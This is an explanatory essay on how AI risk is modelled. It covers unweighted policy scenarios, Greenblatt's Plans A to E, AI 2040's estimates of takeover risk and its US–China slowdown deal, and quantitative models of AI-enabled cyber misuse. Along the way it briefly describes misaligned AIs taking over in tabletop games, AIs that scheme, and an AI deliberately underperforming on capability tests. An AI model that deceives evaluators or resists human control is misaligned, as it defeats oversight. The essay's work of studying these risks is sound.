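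The main argument for omitting probabilities is that governments should prepare for several futures, because if they prepare only for the most likely one, they may have nothing ready when another arrives. For *AI Preparedness*, published in April 2026, seven staff members at the Centre for Future Generations assessed more than 40 policy options against the five scenarios. The centre recommended 20 that performed well in all of them, including hiring AI experts into government and using AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. If one option is better than the alternatives in every scenario, officials can choose it without agreeing on a forecast.

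*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) describes the view that managers should treat all scenarios as equally likely and prepare for each, because the purpose of scenarios is to stop managers from extrapolating trends. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports a controlled experiment supporting a version of scenario planning meant to make risk assessors expect surprises. Giving the ten endings probabilities that add up to 100% could also wrongly suggest that they cover everything that might happen.

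Probabilities are also hard to estimate when readers can influence the outcome. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that decisions made today will shape which futures become possible or probable. Estimating the probability of Diplomacy would require forecasting what the officials who read the study will do. Estimating the chance of a ban on AI research involves the same difficulty.

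Without probabilities, a reader can't tell a likely ending from a remote one. Some will assume the endings are about equally likely, and some guides to the method recommend choosing scenarios that are, according to the forum post *Scenario planning*. CFG didn't select its scenarios on that basis, so there is no reason to give each ending 10%. Climate researchers have argued for much the same reasons, for more than two decades, about whether emissions scenarios should have probabilities.

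Officials with limited money also need probabilities to choose between policies that do well in different futures. Suppose two measures cost the same. The first has a benefit of 4 in every scenario, and the second has a benefit of 10 in Take-off and 1 in each of the others. If the five scenarios are equally likely, the first is better, with an average benefit of 4 compared with 2.8. If Take-off is more than one-third likely, the second is better. Officials who look for measures that do well in every scenario would choose the first however likely Take-off is. *AI Preparedness* gives priority to robust options over ones that suit a particular scenario.

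Testing policies is harder still when the scenarios already contain policies. *AI Preparedness* recommends that Europe develop technology for verifying international AI agreements, but in *Multipolar world* the EU already helps to run the monitoring. The recommendation's benefit in that future depends on what Europe would have done without it. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, avoids this problem by leaving out policy interventions so that officials can add them and see what changes.

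Because the scenarios are unweighted, they also can't reflect new evidence. In Plateau, AI progress levels off by late 2026, which hasn't happened, but the scenario still counts as much as the other four. CFG has worked on a dashboard that compares the scenarios with indicators such as world GDP and unemployment, according to *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, a page on the grant-funding site Manifund. The dashboard could show which scenario the world most resembles without assigning probabilities. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), a German outlook covering the next 36 months, goes further by weighing three projections of how fast AI will advance.

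*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* argues that scenario planners should combine approaches that use probabilities with approaches that don't. Millett describes the case for Bayesian probabilities, which openly include assumptions and expert judgement instead of relying on past trends. CFG could assign these to the splits that depend on luck, but not to its readers' own choices. In Take-off, for example, experts could estimate how likely the AIs are to be misaligned if labs postpone alignment work, and how likely if they don't. A European official can't choose between abundance and *Loss of control*, but could use the difference between the two estimates to judge how much it is worth spending to get the alignment work done first.

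## Plans A to E and AI 2040: risk stated for each level of political will

A safety researcher at an AI company has to guess how much time the company will allow for safety work, because a method that takes ten years is no use if the company will pause for only three months. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts the possibilities into five plans by political will, meaning how much governments and companies will give up to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, which needs the most political will, and 75% under Plan E, which needs almost none.

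| Plan | Who acts | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years, with heavy investment and a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of 2–9 months, followed by a quick and perhaps clumsy handoff of the work to AIs |
| D | A small team inside a company | A little computing power, used to get safety research out of AIs and prepare a handoff |
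| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the priority is to build political will |

Each figure is conditional on a particular plan, so if two people accept all of Greenblatt's views about the technology but expect different plans, one could put the overall risk near 7% and the other near 75%.

Greenblatt also helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), in which the team behind AI 2027 recommends a version of Plan A. Thomas Larsen led the work, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the other authors. Lifland compares the plans in a supplement. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) reports Lifland's estimates and the odds that five of the authors give each plan.

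| Plan in AI 2040 | Time from automated coding to an AI that could take over | Takeover risk | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 6 years | 28% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI and spend the extra lead on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow American companies through regulation | 1.5 years | 55% | 25% | 8–25% |
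| C: the leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 60% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 75% | 10% | 25–50% |

The plans are roughly the same as in Greenblatt's post, although Plan B now involves sabotage. Lifland assumes that the US attempts each plan from early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D. A great future is less likely than avoiding a takeover because AIs that obey people could still help somebody become a dictator or win a war.

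AI 2040 gives its authors' individual estimates of takeover risk under Plan A, which range from 19% to 30%, compared with 7% in Greenblatt's post. The two plans may differ in their assumptions. Greenblatt's assumes strong cooperation, while a government could attempt the plan in AI 2040 and carry it out badly.

### Adding up the plans

To get an overall risk R, multiply the probability p of each plan by the takeover risk r under that plan, and add the results:

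R = p(A)r(A) + p(B)r(B) + p(C+)r(C+) + p(C)r(C) + p(D)r(D) + p(other)r(other)

The published ranges don't determine the total risk, because their low and high ends can come from different authors. One set of odds within those ranges is 10% each for Plans A and B, 15% each for C+ and C, 40% for D and 10% for anything else. With Lifland's risk estimates, the five plans contribute 55 percentage points, 30 of them from Plan D. The remaining futures could add zero to 10 points, so the overall risk would be between 55% and 65%.

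Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk by 0.10 × (0.75 − 0.60), or 1.5 points, whatever the probabilities of the other plans. Moving them to Plan A instead would lower it by 4.7 points.

The authors gave separate estimates, which differ on both politics and takeover risk. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo have nearly the same political forecast, giving Plan D a 28% and 30% chance respectively, but Greenblatt puts the takeover risk under Plan D at 45% and Kokotajlo puts it at 90%. Plan D therefore adds about 13 percentage points to Greenblatt's overall risk and 27 to Kokotajlo's. Larsen and Lifland differ about politics instead, with Larsen giving Plan D a 50% chance and Lifland 25%.

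Under Plan C, Greenblatt estimates the takeover risk at about 20% and Kokotajlo at roughly 70%. Moving ten points of probability from Plan D to Plan C would therefore lower the overall takeover risk by about 2.5 points on Greenblatt's estimates and 2 on Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo is far more worried overall, but he expects a smaller benefit from a few months of caution by one company.

These calculations probably overstate what a campaign for more caution would achieve, because they treat every version of a plan as equally risky. The companies easiest to move from Plan D to Plan C are those already close to slowing down. They are probably safer than the typical Plan D company before the move and riskier than the typical Plan C company after it. If their risk falls from 70% to 63%, shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the overall risk by only 0.7 points.

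### Preparing for a plan or making it more likely

Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go towards Plans C and D, and stresses the role that AI companies' staff and leaders would play. The weighted sum helps to explain why, because research that helps under only one plan can't remove more risk than that plan contributes to the total. Plan A's 7% takeover risk would contribute only about one percentage point, even if Plan A had a 15% chance, the highest that any of the five authors gives it. Research that cut the takeover risk under Plan D by a third would remove about four points, by Greenblatt's figures.

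Plan E is more dangerous than Plan D, but hardly anyone in a Plan E world would use the research. Greenblatt therefore recommends working to increase political will in that case.

He and Larsen followed similar priorities when they wrote AI 2040's technical roadmap. The scenario recommends Plan A, but *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that the roadmap is for a responsible company in a Plan C world.

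Campaigning for Plan A can still make sense, because by Lifland's numbers, moving three percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces the risk about as much as moving ten from Plan D to Plan C. An advocate also needs to know how hard each shift would be, which the table doesn't show.

A researcher choosing which technique to develop can mostly treat political will as something to forecast. But the same researcher might also be able to persuade the company to slow down, in which case the forecast depends partly on what the researcher does. According to Hamamoto, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in late July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. If they had all assumed Plan D would happen and worked only on preparing for it, they would have made that outcome more likely.

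AI 2040 presents the plans as options on a flowchart for the American president in 2029, like the options of a decision node. The president doesn't fully control which plan happens, because China has to accept any deal the US offers. In AI 2040's sketches of Plans B, C and D, talks fail because the US won't let China check whether the US is complying. The US does control whether to allow inspections, so that choice would make a better decision node than "Plan A".

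### The deal in AI 2040

In AI 2040, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without government action, and a deal between the US and China delays it until 2040. Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

| Date in the story | Governments | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little, and AI becomes the biggest election issue | Keep racing, and build data centres that cost twice the US military budget |
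| 2029 | The US proposes a deal, China accepts, and most other countries join | Declare their chips, admit foreign inspectors and stop new training runs, but keep serving customers |
| 2030 | Allow research to restart, with each country regulating its own industry | Publish how they train their models |
| 2032–34 | Limit the growth of computing power and robots, and use permit fees to pay citizens a dividend | Buy permits, while dozens of competitors catch up with the leaders |
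| 2035 | Halt increases in AI capability | Work on alignment with AIs that match the best human experts |
| 2040 | Gradually loosen the rules | Start scaling carefully towards superintelligence |

The deal has four principles. Governments slow AI development whenever they lack high confidence that it is safe. Companies publish almost all their research but keep their customers' conversations private. Slower progress and open research together let companies in many countries reach the same level. Finally, governments keep the progress reversible, so that a country that abandons the deal can't race ahead with all the computing power built up under it.

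To make this last principle work, the US and China build their new data centres where the other could easily destroy them. China builds in Canada and the US in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, each side loses its new computing power, and the authors hope this prospect discourages both from leaving. They call the arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction".

Under Plan A, each country can see what the others' companies are doing, and then, as Kokotajlo puts it, they yell, bargain, threaten and plead. The plan has no global regulator, and he is frustrated that many critics think it would concentrate power in a world authority. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, expected most people to discuss the plan without reading it.

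In AI 2040, AI capability keeps rising until 2035 despite the slowdown, and the economic model has American output growing by about 50% in 2032 alone. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, doubts that any realistic scenario includes such growth. If he is right, the citizens' dividend would be smaller, and voters would have less reason to keep supporting the deal.

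### A recommendation with predictions inside it

The AI Futures Project describes Plan A as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, calls Plan A a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. But most of the scenario is a forecast of what would follow if governments accepted the main recommendations. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many ambitious plans prove unworkable once somebody works out in detail how they would unfold, which is why the authors assume their policies are adopted.

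In influence-diagram terms, AI 2040 sets the policy and predicts its consequences. The slowdown ending of AI 2027 also follows a choice made from outside the story, but its later events were picked because they lead to a good outcome. AI 2040 tells a mostly successful story too, but Lifland gives Plan A only a 42% chance of a great future, so readers shouldn't take the story's ending as the expected result. It also includes a branch in which regulators wrongly approve a dangerous system.

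It isn't always clear which parts of the story the authors recommend and which they only predict. For example, foreigners receive a much smaller dividend than Americans. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo said that the authors recommend the dividend but only predict the unequal split. He would prefer equal payments in the long run, and he accepts that the authors could have separated recommendations from predictions more clearly.

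### A 5–20% chance, and a 15% risk

According to 80,000 Hours, the authors think there is a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply about a 0.75–3% chance that the world adopts such a plan and still ends in catastrophe. That figure excludes the risk of catastrophe in the other 80–95% of futures, where the world doesn't adopt such a plan.

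The overall risk depends mainly on the risk in futures without Plan A. If Plan A has a 10% chance and the average risk without it is 20%, the overall risk is 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 19.5%. If the average risk without it is 75%, the overall risk is 69%. Both results are consistent with the two published figures.

The 5–20% range is slightly higher than the 3–15% in the comparison of plans, which Hamamoto checked in October. The higher range includes plans that merely resemble Plan A, which may explain the difference. Kokotajlo's 15% is lower than the authors' 19–30% takeover risk for Plan A, even though a takeover would presumably count as a catastrophe. He may have been thinking of a version of the plan that governments carry out well.

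Kokotajlo considers several parts of the plan unlikely, including a major deal with China and any rule that makes companies move much more slowly than they could. He thinks full research transparency is probably the least likely, although he argued for it when some of his coauthors would have settled for ordinary audits. A government could therefore reach a deal that resembles Plan A but lacks one of its main safeguards, and an estimate of the risk under Plan A wouldn't apply to that deal.

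### Playing the plan out

Tabletop exercises provide some evidence of what happens with and without a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his team had run about 100. Most start a few months before AI research becomes fully automated, and the players act as they think their governments, companies or AIs would. These usually end with superintelligent AIs that could easily take over if they were misaligned. In about ten others, the US and China have already agreed informally to try something like Plan A, and those have gone much better on average.

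Some of the Plan A games still ended badly. In about two of them, governments limited computing power but did not make research transparent. Alignment research made little progress because too few people could study advanced AIs. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another game, researchers solved alignment, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

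These results can't supply the probabilities missing from the weighted sum. The person playing the AIs often decides whether they are aligned, so the number of takeovers partly reflects that person's opinion. The Plan A games also begin after the step the authors consider unlikely.

About four of the ordinary games ended with an international agreement to shut AI down and rebuild it safely. In these games, governments agreed because a rogue AI was already loose on the internet. Like a lab's pause, such an agreement is a sign of danger as well as a way to reduce it, and the same could be true of a real Plan A. The risk might be much higher in a world that adopts Plan A after a disaster than in one that adopts it early, so a single conditional risk for Plan A has to average over both.

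### Would governments agree?

One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that the scenario relies on unstated political assumptions. By 2028, its politicians believe that superintelligence is close and that any response must involve China. The reader thought most politicians would treat AI and China as separate issues. He also pointed out that none of the plans has the US government take over the AI companies, although it has the legal power to do so and public anger could make the idea popular. He doubted that any government convinced of the danger would leave such systems under private control.

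If he is right about nationalisation, the plans omit an option that might deserve a substantial probability. Plan B merges the main American AI projects under the president's control but combines this with a campaign against China. A government that nationalised its companies and then made a deal with China wouldn't fit any of the plans well.

Kokotajlo replies to doubts about cooperation by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by themselves, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. AI could turn on the country that built it or help its leader seize power there. This would give many Americans reasons to want a deal even if they didn't trust China. He also points to the Second World War, when the US and the Soviet Union planned their war effort together while Soviet agents spied on the American atomic bomb project.

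A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post pointed out that fear of AI doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. Two frightened governments might agree to a lower limit on AI capability, but each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. Another commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments even when they would benefit from breaking them. Neither commenter gave a number, and the evidence from arms control is mixed. Alexander notes that the START and New START nuclear treaties lasted for decades before the last of them expired in 2026, while the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years.

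### Could they check?

For the first year, inspectors could verify the deal without any new technology by visiting data centres and confirming that the machines were switched off. Keeping the machines off would be expensive because they would also stop serving customers, so in AI 2040 governments fit devices that let chips run existing models but not train new ones. Kokotajlo estimates that developing and making the first set of verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion. After that, he expects verification to add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

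By the end of 2029 in the story, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI computing power. Hamamoto reports that 0.001% of the total equals about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the total is about 280 million and the hidden share could be up to 2.8 million. That would be a very large secret project today, but by 2034 in the story the world has the equivalent of 60 billion H100s, and 2.8 million is less than 0.005% of that. The authors calculate that a secret project using the chips that escape tracking would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

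This calculation assumes that a secret project can't make up for its lack of chips with a much better algorithm. A commenter on the launch post thought researchers would probably find an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that open publication would then spread it to everyone. He wanted legal limits on sharing AI research. The AI 2040 team replied that the plan tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting researchers' speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret without the other finding out.

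Algorithms are also hard to regulate because nobody can count them. A different commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a technique that makes its model slightly smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are busy with complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish. By the time it contacts India, companies in Europe and the US have copied the technique. Months later, tests suggest that AIs trained this way are more likely to scheme, and the president has to decide whether a change in a test score is worth a confrontation. The commenter doubted that regulating algorithms could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

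Romeo Dean, another AI 2040 author, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress must come from regulation, not just transparency. Kokotajlo thinks failure would most likely come from regulators approving a system they wrongly think is safe. He considers this mistake most likely in the early years, before regulators have gained experience.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that Plan A could make a later race more dangerous. The deal allows computing power to grow enormously while limiting its use to speed up AI research. If the deal fails, companies could race to superintelligence much faster than they could have without it. He is particularly concerned that the deal could make an explosive takeoff possible where a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented one.

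This objection is in tension with the argument about hidden chips. As the world builds more computing power under the deal, a secret project matters less, but a collapse of the deal could be worse.

Kokotajlo agrees that this is a problem, and says it is why the plan makes progress reversible. If the deal collapses and both sides destroy the new data centres, the world should return roughly to where it was before the deal, but with better alignment research and a more alert public. He therefore expects a failed deal to be no worse than no deal. He also expects difficult negotiations over who can destroy which data centres, and thinks it "very plausible" that these will fail. Davidson's objection would apply in full to a deal that allowed the growth but did not provide for destroying the data centres.

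The objection is more serious when the risk without a deal is lower. Suppose that risk is 75%, as in Lifland's estimate for Plan D, and that with a deal the risk would be 15% if the deal held and 90% if it collapsed. The deal is then worth making if it has more than a 20% chance of holding. If the risk is only 10% without a deal, and with one would be 2% if the deal held and 40% if it collapsed, the deal needs more than about a 79% chance of holding.

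One way to avoid the problem is to stop building computing power. Plan S, in which countries halt frontier AI development indefinitely, comes closer to doing this. A commenter proposed a stricter version in which governments destroy the factories and machines that make advanced chips. He estimated that rebuilding them and training new frontier systems would take 10 to 20 years, giving diplomats time to revive a failed agreement.

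The AI 2040 team replied that this could be as good as Plan A or better. But a secret project with 100,000 chips would matter far more in a world with few other chips, particularly if it kept improving its algorithms during long negotiations. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A mainly because he doesn't expect a halt to last. If he became convinced that countries could make agreements that stay stable for decades, he would consider that a strong argument for something closer to Plan S.

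### Regulating at home first

Since publication, Kokotajlo has told 80,000 Hours that he wished the story had shown the US regulating its own companies first and then asking China to match it. He thinks this order is more plausible and a better strategy, because China would take an American proposal more seriously if the US had already accepted some of the burden. Regulating first could let China catch up slightly, but he notes that Chinese companies get much of their progress from American work, so a slower American industry would slow them too.

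His own forecast is another reason to start early. He thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, but the deal in AI 2040 doesn't begin until 2029. If he is right, Plan A as written has an even chance of starting after the automation it was meant to precede.

In August 2026, the team published options for domestic rules, including a temporary pause and minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research. On 30 September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and that cutting this to about 10% would slow the race significantly.

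Lifland's comparison lists domestic regulation separately as Plan C+, with a takeover risk of 55%. If Plan C+ can also lead to the international deal in Plan A, the risk after choosing it depends on what China does next. For example, if there is a 30% chance that China joins and the risk falls to Plan A's 28%, the overall risk after the US decides to regulate is about 47%. Using 55% would undervalue that decision because it leaves out the possible deal, while using 28% would assume China's consent.

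## Risk models built for labs and regulators

A government that regulates its own AI companies has to decide whether each new system is safe enough to release. In its code of practice, the EU asks developers of the most advanced AI to model the largest risks from their systems with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out in their report on the workshop with 22 experts that the code doesn't define these methods and that there is no consensus on what they are.

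Two research groups have proposed risk models for labs and regulators. Both started by modeling people who misuse AI for cyberattacks, because more data exists on cyberattacks than on most other AI risks. Their models are meant to inform the decision about deployment, but do not represent it.

### From test scores to annual damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-step method meant to let developers and regulators make claims such as "we are 90% confident that a system with this test score would lead to over $1 billion of expected damage a year".

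1. **Choose scenarios.** Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. There were 560 possible combinations. The team modelled nine, favouring ones that are common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI.
2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from a success. The probability of success is broken down further into the stages of an attack.
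3. **Set a baseline.** The team estimates each factor for a world where attackers get no useful help from AI, using historical records, and a specialist reviews the results. To test one reviewer, the team falsified three of 12 probabilities, and he objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators.** An indicator is something measurable about an AI system that helps to estimate a factor. The team used two sets of computer-security tests.
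5. **Estimate what AI adds.** Experts say what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers, and then revise them.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A simulation picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. Many repetitions show how likely different amounts of damage are.

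Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these figures to 150 groups, 12 attempts and a 2% success rate, the expected damage rises to $36 million. The higher success rate contributes more to the increase than either of the other changes.

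Having nine experts complete the process for one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary by the research organisation SaferAI. For the other eight scenarios, the team used language models to simulate experts. This makes the method affordable, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risk is being assessed.

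Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and decreased it in the other two. The decreases may partly reflect that the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. A critic who commented on SaferAI's summary doubted that scores on these tests are much help in judging the potential impact of a system such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. SaferAI accepted that relying on two sets of tests was a serious limitation and said it was working on adding other evidence.

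### What a lab can learn from the result

The first two factors depend on whether and how often attackers decide to attack. The model treats these as uncertain quantities, so they are chance nodes.

Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the AI's dangerous capabilities, either because they have bypassed the lab's safeguards or because they are using a modified version of a model that anyone can download. The safeguards are therefore not a variable in the risk estimate, and the $36 million in the example is the risk if they fail. To decide whether to deploy, a lab also needs to know how likely that failure is. The method leaves this to a later stage, in which the user works out how effective the safeguards must be to keep the risk below a threshold and then measures the existing ones.

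The baseline assumes attackers get no useful help from any AI, so it isn't the risk if the lab withholds only its own system. If attackers can already do $30 million of damage a year with other companies' systems, withholding this one prevents $6 million of damage a year, not the $26 million that a comparison with the baseline would suggest.

### Safeguards inside the model

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network that includes defences as nodes, whereas Barrett and Baum attached safety policies to their fault tree from outside. In the paper's example about fraudulent emails, the AI's skill with language and the quality of email filters both affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. A larger network would end in a node for the overall risk, with states such as "low" and "intolerable". The published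 example shows how the nodes connect but doesn't include a full set of probabilities.

The network would let a regulator define a threshold as a probability. Many companies' current thresholds use words such as "meaningful" or "significant", which a developer can interpret to suit itself. Jackson and colleagues stress that thresholds matter only if they are tied to decisions, such as halting development or restricting deployment. The workshop report says a threshold could, for example, trigger a pause in deployment or a mandatory audit. The network can't determine how much risk is tolerable, and its designers consider that a question for society.

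In an illustrative network, the risk of intolerable damage in a given year is 2% if attackers can't use the AI's dangerous capabilities and 20% if they can. A regulator requires a pause if the risk is above 5% and an audit if it is between 3% and 5%. Without a safeguard, deployment gives attackers access and the risk is 20%, so the lab must pause. A safeguard with a 90% chance of holding reduces the risk to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%, so the lab may deploy but the regulator orders an audit.

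Users could also test a safeguard by changing the state of its node. As with a lab's pause, they would have to treat the change as imposed from outside. Otherwise, if labs put their strongest safeguards on their most dangerous systems, adding a safeguard would make the system look more dangerous.

### Will the developer act on the result?

The 2% risk from withholding holds only if a lab told to pause does so. If there is a 30% chance that it deploys without a safeguard anyway, the risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%, or 7.4%, which is above the limit the rule was supposed to enforce. The lab's board can ignore this figure because it controls the decision, but a regulator with weak powers needs it and should treat the lab's compliance as a chance node.

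Developers may not always follow thresholds they set for themselves. In an early version of its safety framework, OpenAI suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed this measure, and Jackson and colleagues couldn't establish why. When they reviewed the industry, six companies hadn't published the safety frameworks they had promised. These cases concern voluntary commitments, so they are weaker evidence about how companies would respond to a legal order.

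A lab could also follow the rule but understate the risk. In the example, the system passes only if the safeguard has at least an 83% chance of holding. If the lab claims 90% and the auditors find the true figure is 80%, the risk is 5.6% and the lab must pause. Without the audit, this fairly small exaggeration would have gotten the system approved.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests dividing the work so that developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with thresholds set in advance before certifying a system for deployment. Participants in the 2026 workshop added that no organisation should audit a developer it has provided services to. They also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a risk before anyone has found a way to reduce it, because those people might otherwise keep quiet.

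Independent auditors could still be wrong if the tests they rely on fail to reveal what an AI can do. This might happen because the testers didn't try hard enough or because the AI deliberately did badly. Murray and colleagues note that such a failure would make the estimates too low in every scenario, and they expect its probability to matter more than any other number in the model.

### A rival's system

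Now suppose a rival has a 50% chance of deploying an equivalent system without a safeguard, whatever the first lab does. Attackers need access to only one of the two systems.

| First lab's choice | Risk without a rival | Risk with the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds | 2% | 11% |
| Deploys with a safeguard | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Deploys without a safeguard | 20% | 20% |

When the first lab has a rival, the total risk is above 5% whatever the first lab does. A regulator that applies the 5% limit to total risk would therefore block the first lab's safeguarded system, even though blocking it lowers the risk by less than one percentage point.

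Many companies avoid this problem by measuring how much a new system adds to what existing AI systems allow. Jackson and colleagues object that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. If every release increases the expected damage by 10%, eight releases more than double it, and each developer can truthfully report a small increase. A lab can use the comparison to see the effect of its own decision, but a regulator also has to track the total.

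In the example, a regulator with authority over both labs can do better by requiring the same safeguard on the rival's system. If the two safeguards fail independently, both labs can deploy and the risk is at most about 4.6%.

The rival in the table doesn't react to what the first lab does, and the two groups say little about such reactions, though they recognise that other developers' systems matter. Murray and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing the risk models' predictions with real attacks should track the best open-source systems as well as the best closed ones, since attackers can use both.

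### Attackers and defenders who adapt

Attackers, defenders and the police all respond to one another. Murray and colleagues mention a criminal group that used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal data, but increasingly only steals data. The researchers expect to have to revise or replace their models constantly. In the current versions, they also assume that defences stay the same as AI improves, although AI will help defenders too.

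The critic of SaferAI's summary thought these omissions made the method less accurate than asking experts how much damage to expect. Attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, defenders would invest more as their losses grew, and companies or governments might take extreme measures if damage seemed likely to become very high. An expert estimating total damage can take all of this into account.

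SaferAI agreed that the biggest drawback of its models was probably that they are static, but it doubted that experts would do better with the broad question, because each might imagine a different scenario. It argued that narrow questions make it easier to see where experts disagree. The critic replied that if experts agree on the parts but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have already decided that for them. SaferAI hopes to try both approaches and compare the results.

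When the client is a government, the total risk also depends partly on what the client does, just as the probability of a ban on AI research does. The question put to experts should therefore specify an assumed government response and leave them to predict what attackers and defenders will do. SaferAI's method leaves out government intervention, which makes its forecasts worse but avoids this problem.

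A Bayesian network can't easily represent these reactions. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, which leads to better defences, which make attacks less profitable. This is a loop, and the arrows in a standard network can't form one. Jackson and colleagues write that modelers could instead use separate nodes for successive periods, or simulate many attackers and defenders who respond to each other. Using separate nodes adds many more numbers to estimate, and participants worried that the field already has too few resources to keep its models up to date. They generally agreed that modelers should update a model at regular intervals and also when something important changes, such as when a much more capable AI is released.

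### Independence and the choice of formalism

Murray and colleagues don't model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although they expect more people to attack when attacks are more likely to work. Leaving out this link has the same effect as ignoring the correlation between Carlsmith's premises. In the earlier example, AI led to 150 groups with a 2% success rate and $36 million of damage. Suppose the 150 and the 2% are averages of two equally likely cases, one with 100 groups and a 1% success rate and the other with 200 groups and a 3% rate. The expected damage is then $42 million.

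Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, and the workshop report says this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others. But a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related. Experts would have to estimate those relationships with very little data, which could add more uncertainty than it removes.

The participants didn't agree on a formalism either. The candidates include fault trees, event trees (which work forwards from a first event to its possible outcomes), Bayesian networks and influence diagrams. If two teams use different formalisms for the same risk, their results are difficult to compare. One proposal was to run several models side by side, as climate scientists do. If the same safeguard is the most effective in every model, a lab can choose it even though the models' damage estimates differ.

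Enforcing a threshold requires an estimate of the total risk, so agreement on rankings isn't enough. Participants thought that many current models give only a lower bound, because they cover a small part of what could go wrong. A regulator with a limit of $20 million a year could reject a system because a single scenario comes to $36 million. But if accurate estimates for all nine modelled scenarios added up to $15 million, the regulator still couldn't conclude that the system was within the limit, because the scenarios nobody modelled might add more than $5 million.
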